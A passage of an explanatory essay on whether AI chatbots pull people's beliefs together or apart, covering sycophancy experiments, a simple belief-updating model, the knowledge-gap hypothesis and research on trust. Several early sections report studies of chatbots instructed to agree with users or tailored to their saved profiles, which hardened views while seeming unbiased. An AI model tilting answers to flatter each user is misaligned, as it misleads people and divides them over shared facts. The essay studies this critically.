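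The ordinary chatbot drew people together despite its bias. Without any chatbot, the final choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth. With the sycophantic chatbot, it was only 0.03 smaller, which could be chance. Sycophancy therefore cancelled the benefit but didn't push people further apart. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

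Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned from the opposing arguments and allowed for the bias they expected, much like Egorov and Sonin's sophisticated users. Their evidence fits this explanation, since the chatbot improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who didn't. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, instructing GPT-4o to agree with users also made no detectable difference.

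The studies probably disagree for two reasons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbots mostly on practical decisions that few people have spent years arguing about, while Rathje and colleagues chose some of the most divisive issues in American politics. People may be less able, or less willing, to discount a pleasing answer about abortion than one about a savings plan. The strength of the sycophancy also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the ordinary chatbots in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues had no effect on attitudes, so only the versions instructed to agree hardened people's views.

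There is fairly good evidence that ordinary chatbots don't polarize people, but it comes from conversations of a few minutes with a chatbot that had no memory of the user. If a saved profile makes some models as one-sided as the researchers' sycophantic versions, the results from those versions would better predict how such models affect users.

### How flattery affects trust

People are poor at noticing when a chatbot tilts its answers towards their own views. The sycophantic chatbots seemed unbiased to the people whose views they hardened, and participants in *Artificial Ideologies* likewise thought an assistant that shared their politics was more objective. To explain this, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites research showing that people who judge a source's accuracy by whether it agrees with their own reasoning come to overtrust like-minded sources, even if that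 reasoning is only slightly biased.

ChatGPT persuaded people less after DiGiuseppe and Robison warned them that it opposed their party. A chatbot that leans towards each user's beliefs would remove this defence, because neither Republicans nor Democrats would have a reason to suspect it.

Sycophancy could therefore raise trust in every group while making the groups' beliefs diverge. Nina and Carl, as naive users, would each find their answer from the chatbot about the minimum wage welcome and believable. If a pollster called the next day, both might say they trusted the chatbot more than before. The poll would show trust rising equally on the left and the right, but it wouldn't show that Nina and Carl now disagreed about a fact they used to agree on.

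Equal trust across parties, which surveys have mostly found so far, is therefore weak evidence that chatbots give a country shared beliefs. A better test would have Republicans and Democrats put the same factual questions to the chatbots they normally use, with saved memories switched on, and record both the answers and how much each person trusts the chatbot. If the answers differed by party but trust didn't, people would be trusting the same brand of chatbot while getting different facts from it.

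Users may like about as much agreement as they already get from chatbots, which would give companies little reason to increase or reduce it. Participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, people found a more sycophantic version of a chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were slightly less likely to want to use it again.

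*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, on Hall's newsletter, argues that companies should let users openly choose a chatbot's political leaning instead of quietly personalizing its advice. The federal rules against "woke AI" permit this, because they allow partisan answers that users have asked for or can readily see. An open choice would make some naive users sophisticated, since people who picked a conservative chatbot would know which way to correct its answers. In Egorov and Sonin's model, though, even users who correct perfectly learn less from a tilted answer than from an untilted one.

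## When unequal trust brings groups together and when it divides them

Nina's and Carl's beliefs moved apart because the chatbot told them different things, but two groups' beliefs can also move apart after both hear the same answer. Whether this happens depends on what each group believed at the start and how much weight it gives the chatbot's answer.

A small model shows how these combine. Let *b* be a group's average belief in some claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let *a* be the chatbot's answer on the same scale. After some of the group's members have asked the chatbot, the group's average becomes:

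new belief = b + w × (a − b)

The weight *w* is the share of members who ask, multiplied by how far they move towards the answer. If half the members ask and move 60% of the way, *w* is 0.3. This assumes that members who ask start with the same beliefs as members who don't.

### Two groups and one chatbot

Suppose the claim is that flu vaccination keeps many old people out of hospital. Group A starts at 0.6 and group B at 0.4, a gap of 0.20. The chatbot puts the claim at 0.9, except when it tailors its answers.

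| Case | Weight in A | Weight in B | A afterwards | B afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trust | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Unequal trust | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Equal trust, but B hears 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| B distrusts the chatbot and moves 28% less | 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| B moves 28% less and half as many of its members ask | 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

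With equal weights, each group moves 30% of the way to the answer. B starts further away, so it moves more, and the gap shrinks by 30%. The gap shrinks by the same amount whatever the answer is, so a chatbot that told both groups the same falsehood would bring them together just as much.

When the two groups give AI advice unequal weight, both end up closer to the correct answer but further from each other, so polls would show people becoming better informed and more divided.

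When the chatbot tailors its answers and the weights are equal, the new gap is a mixture of the old one and the difference between the two answers:

new gap = (1 − w) × old gap + w × difference between the answers

The gap therefore grows only if the answers differ by more than the groups' beliefs already did. If A heard 0.9 and B heard 0.8, the gap would still shrink, to 0.17. This may be why the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people's beliefs closer together even though its answers favoured each user's leaning.

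### The break-even point

A moves by its weight times 0.3, its distance from the answer, and B moves by its weight times 0.5. The gap widens when B moves less than A, which happens when:

B's weight ÷ A's weight < (a − b of A) ÷ (a − b of B) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

B can therefore trust the chatbot much less than A does, and the groups will still converge. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, warning people that ChatGPT opposed their party cut persuasion by 28%. A cut of that size would leave B with 0.72 of A's weight, and the gap would still narrow from 0.20 to about 0.18. At the top of their confidence interval, a 40% cut, B would have 0.6 of A's weight and the gap would stay at 0.20.

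Outside an experiment, a warning can also make people less likely to ask for AI advice. If B's members move 0.72 times as far as A's when they ask, the gap widens once they are less than five-sixths as likely to ask as A's (0.6 ÷ 0.72 = 0.83). Republicans and Democrats use chatbots about equally, so AI advice is probably bringing the parties closer together for now.

The break-even point also depends on what the groups already believe about the question. If A already stood at 0.85, B would need only a tenth of A's weight for the gap to narrow, because A would already be close to the chatbot's answer. If both groups started at 0.5, any difference in trust would open a gap. Unequal trust should therefore divide people most on questions neither group has made up its mind about, such as a new virus or an unfamiliar tax. If the chatbot's answer lies between the two groups, they converge whatever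 their weights, as the hardliners did in Burn-Murdoch's simulation.

### What the model omits

The model covers one round of questions and assumes that beliefs don't change afterward. In practice they mostly drift back toward their starting point, as they did within months in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If both groups drift back fully, the gap returns to 0.20 whether the chatbot narrowed or widened it, so the effect lasts only if people keep asking the chatbot.

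Repeated questions can reverse the result. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and no fading, the gap grows to 0.33 after two rounds because A moves toward the advice faster than B. Then A has little distance left to move while B continues to move slowly, and by the ninth round the gap is smaller than it was at the start. A widening gap can therefore be a stage on the way to agreement, provided that B keeps asking.

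Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated communities of 500 people who repeatedly averaged their opinions with those of others whose opinions were close to their own. Without AI, these communities often split into clusters. Rodrigo then added an AI "oracle" that reported the average opinion of the whole community. All opinions converged when everyone gave the oracle some weight, even 1%, but clusters often survived when people used the average it reported only if it was close to their own opinion.

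In those simulations, nobody had independent access to the truth, and the communities converged on about 0.5 although the true value was 0.8. This shows that a community can agree on a wrong answer, but it doesn't predict the effects of real chatbots, which draw on far more than an average of their users' opinions.

There is little evidence from real conversations. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compares networks of people, AI models, or both. The mixed network converged faster than the human one, which ended up the most polarized. But the human and mixed networks ran only once each, so the difference could be due to chance.

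Finally, people can lose trust in AI after it makes errors, and some groups may get more errors than others. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain that statistical models become more accurate in common situations by becoming less accurate in rare ones. Small groups are therefore more likely to get poor answers. Members who notice will give the AI's advice less weight, but those who don't will keep moving towards wrong answers. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' students mostly didn't notice.

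### The knowledge gap

Media researchers described a version of the unequal-weights case long before chatbots. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that as the media report more on a subject, people of higher social status learn about it faster than others, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow. They measured status by education. In their hypothesis, the gap can grow even if everyone learns something.

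Their most striking evidence came from national polls about whether humans would reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated Americans who expected it rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among people with only a grade-school education, it reached 38%. In the model, with the answer set to 1, the college-educated group's weight was above 0.75 and the grade-school group's was at most 0.38. To keep the gap from growing, the grade-school group would have needed at least 0.8 times the college-educated group's weight, but it had at most about half.

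Tichenor and colleagues also studied a 1959 newspaper strike. A week into it, college-educated people in the affected town scored 0.44 points higher than high-school graduates on an 11-item quiz about current events. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08 points. The towns weren't alike, though, and nobody had tested their residents before the strike.

They gave five reasons for the gap, and chatbots bear on each differently:

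- Better-educated people read more easily. A chatbot can rephrase an answer in simpler words, though less educated Americans still find its health information harder to understand.
- They already know more. This still helps with a chatbot, because users have to know what to ask.
- They discuss public affairs with more people, which a chatbot doesn't change.
- They seek out more information. This may matter more with chatbots, which mostly wait for a question, than with a television that is already on.
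- Science and politics appeared mainly in print, which higher-status people read more.

Tichenor and colleagues thought television might level knowledge because its use depended less on education. Chatbot use in Europe falls somewhere in between. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares generative AI use in 16 countries in 2025 with internet use in the same countries when a similar share of adults, about a third, had used it. The gap in use between people with high and low education was roughly half as large for AI. The gap shrank partly because Europeans are now better educated. In the seven or eight countries where the comparison was possible, allowing for this cuts the reduction from 28 percentage points to about 10 or 11.

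More recent reviews of the hypothesis are mixed. One that pooled 46 studies found a steady knowledge gap that didn't grow with publicity. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, later pooled studies from 1966 to 2018 and found that more media information did widen gaps between education groups. Online media seemed to widen them especially, while television maintained them. They also found that education predicted knowledge only on politically uncontested subjects, so the hypothesis applies better to moon landings or vaccine side effects than to immigration.

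In the United States, whether chatbots would be expected to pull the health beliefs of more and less educated people apart depends on how use is measured. Pew found that college graduates are 1.9 times as likely as people with a high school education or less to have used a chatbot for health. If both groups start with the same belief and get the same answer, the less educated users would have to shift their beliefs 1.9 times as far to keep the groups' average beliefs equal. KFF found almost no difference by education in monthly use, and with equal use a gap opens only if users in one group shift further.

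Less educated users might move further toward AI advice. Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, argues that as access to AI spreads, inequality will come to depend more on how well people evaluate its answers, and that less educated users are more likely to accept them as they are. In the model, this raises the weight they give the advice, which helps them catch up when the answer is right and misleads them more when it is wrong. Morisco offers no data, and Costello and colleagues found no significant difference by education in how far a chatbot moved conspiracy believers.

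Gaps between more and less educated people do sometimes close. Tichenor and colleagues had little doubt that the 1969 moon walk convinced nearly everyone, but they thought it was an exception, because the press usually stops covering a subject before less educated people have caught up. Chatbots have an advantage over newspapers here, because they can still explain a subject to anyone who thinks to ask, years after it has left the news.

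### When people discount those who disagree

The model treats each group's weight as fixed, but people may give less weight to a source the more its views differ from their own. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) show in *Scientific Polarization* that this habit can divide people permanently, even if they all see the same honest evidence and want to know the truth.

Their real-world example is chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians think that patients with lasting symptoms no longer have the infection, while a minority treat them with long courses of antibiotics. Both groups want to help the patients and can read the same studies, but they distrust each other's evidence. The majority see the minority as quacks, and the minority see the majority as paid by industry.

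In their simulations, researchers choose between a treatment known to work half the time and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each has a degree of belief that the new one is better, tests it if that belief is above 0.5, and shares the results with everyone. They then update their beliefs with a rule for uncertain evidence:

new belief = c × (belief if the evidence is real) + (1 − c) × (belief if it isn't)

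Here *c* is a researcher's confidence that a colleague's evidence is real, and it falls with the distance *d* between their beliefs:

c = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p)

The number *m* sets how quickly mistrust grows with distance *d*, and *p* is the probability the researcher gave such evidence before hearing it. When *m* × *d* reaches 1, *c* equals *p*, so hearing the evidence doesn't change the researcher's beliefs.

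O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of a believer whose confidence in a new treatment is 0.6 and a sceptic whose confidence is 0.3. The believer tests the treatment ten times, finds that it works seven times, and rises to 0.88. The sceptic, who doubts the believer's data, rises only to 0.45, so the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.43. If the sceptic had fully trusted the data, they would have reached 0.68, and the gap would have shrunk to 0.20. Because the two are now further apart, the sceptic discounts the believer's next results even more.

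Without this discounting, every simulated community reached a consensus, usually the right one. With it, 50% of communities across all the settings tested split permanently, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong answer. These shares depend on the settings, and a community counted as split even if only one researcher disagreed. More mistrust also left more people with the false belief. Nobody lacked information, so these communities resemble Nguyen's echo chambers rather than his bubbles.

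The division lasts only if there is some distance at which people ignore each other completely. If they always listen a little, they eventually agree, though it takes two or three times as long as with full trust.

The same condition applies to a chatbot. Suppose groups A and B give it full weight when they agree with it, less as the distance grows, and none at a distance of 0.5. A starts 0.3 away and keeps moving until it reaches the chatbot's position of 0.9. B starts 0.5 away and never moves, so the gap between the groups ends up at 0.50. The experiments suggest that people who talk to a chatbot rarely discount it that heavily, since even those warned against ChatGPT moved 72% as far as the others. But people who refuse to ask a chatbot give it a weight of zero.

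O'Connor and Weatherall don't conclude that people should trust everyone equally. Their simulated researchers are all honest, but real sources sometimes aren't. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that spread misleading results about smoking, and scientists were right to discount them. For the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest having a neutral group review the evidence, hoping that each camp would listen to people whose views are closer to its own than the other camp's are. A chatbot could do this only if both sides saw it as neutral, and it would no longer be useful if it achieved that by tilting its answers to each side.

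### Agreement without trust

The gap in the model measures only common facts, which are one part of shared epistemics. Two experiments show that closing this gap is separate from improving relations between the groups.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), Americans discussed support for Ukraine with a chatbot instructed to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. Polarization was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who talked to a control chatbot, and some difference remained a month later. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the control chatbot was instructed to make people more confident in their opinions. In a second experiment, on immigration, the chatbot, a paid human persuader and a page of text each reduced polarization by about 10 points.

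Their feelings changed much less. On Ukraine, people said they understood their opponents better, but most other measures of hostility barely changed. On immigration, participants could share a dollar with someone from the opposite side, and none of the three methods significantly changed how much they gave.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found the reverse. They had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. When the chatbot claimed to be from the other party and agreed with them, the gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties fell by 11% compared with people who talked to a like-minded chatbot from their own party. They also thought the other party's voters were closer to their own view.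 Their positions on the issue didn't change, and nearly all these effects had disappeared a month later.

Some political scientists think agreement is the wrong thing to measure. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han criticize research on AI and democracy for focusing on reasoned discussion among randomly chosen citizens, the setting where tools like the Habermas Machine seem to fit best. They argue that democracy depends more on lasting publics. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they define a public as a group of people who recognize a shared problem and act on it together, with feedback between what members think and what the group does. People in such groups accept losses because they expect to bargain again.

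Their main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural organizers and child-care providers. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, Black barbershops and part of its rural base supported the decision. Its leaders had met regularly for years to negotiate such differences. The coalition stayed together, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation.

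The example is good evidence that a public can survive deep disagreement about values, but it doesn't show that one could survive equally deep disagreement about facts. In another of Farrell and Han's examples, doctors, patients and donor families argued for a decade over how to allocate kidneys for transplant. They reached a rough compromise on fairness, which would have been much harder if they had disagreed about how many kidneys there were. Common facts are therefore probably necessary for many publics but not enough to create one.

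Farrell and Han also warn that publics can be destructive, as when civic groups in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. They think campaigns that use AI to send each voter a customized appeal may collect votes without building ties between voters, while a tool like the Habermas Machine might help an existing coalition find common purposes. They present this as a research agenda and don't predict which effect will be stronger.

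Members of a public also need some idea of what it is like as a whole. Farrell and Shalizi point out in their own essay that modern societies are too large for their members to know one another, so people learn about the whole from simplified summaries such as censuses and opinion polls. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that if researchers replace human respondents with AI-generated ones, those summaries could lose their connection to the public. Two groups might then agree about what most people think and both be wrong.

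### Trusting chatbots instead of each other

Another worry is that people who come to trust a chatbot will stop trusting each other. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI systems erode expertise, bypass human decisions and "isolate people from each other". A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, explains the argument about isolation: personalized AI displaces relationships between people, and those who are no longer used to the friction of dealing with others will not accept the roles and rules that institutions need. The reviewer says this claim is probably the hardest to dispute.

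The claim that trust in AI replaces trust in human authorities is easy to dispute because hardly anyone has measured it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that more people trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interest than trusted faith or community leaders. This is suggestive, but people may have had little faith in those leaders before chatbots existed. Respondents also trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots, so they hadn't given up on human expertise.

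Distrust of people could also come before trust in AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, from wanting to know when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose an AI. Overall, students chose adults most often, and they preferred humans for social and moral questions. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, and Zhang and colleagues' larger study instead found that people who trusted others more also trusted AI slightly more.

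Even if distrust comes first, chatbots could help preserve it. Derek Black's friendship with a fellow student offered a way out of white nationalism and into a wider circle of people. Someone who gave up the same views after talking to a chatbot might hold more accurate beliefs and still trust nobody outside the movement.

The best reply is that trusting a chatbot is already a way of trusting people. Farrell and Shalizi describe language models as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, that connects users to the people who wrote the training text. When Ruth accepts an answer about the flu vaccine, she is relying on thousands of doctors and researchers, but she doesn't know who they are and credits the chatbot instead. If she later stopped using it because it gave her bad advice about her father's medicines, she would have no more reason than before to trust the doctors behind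 its good answers.
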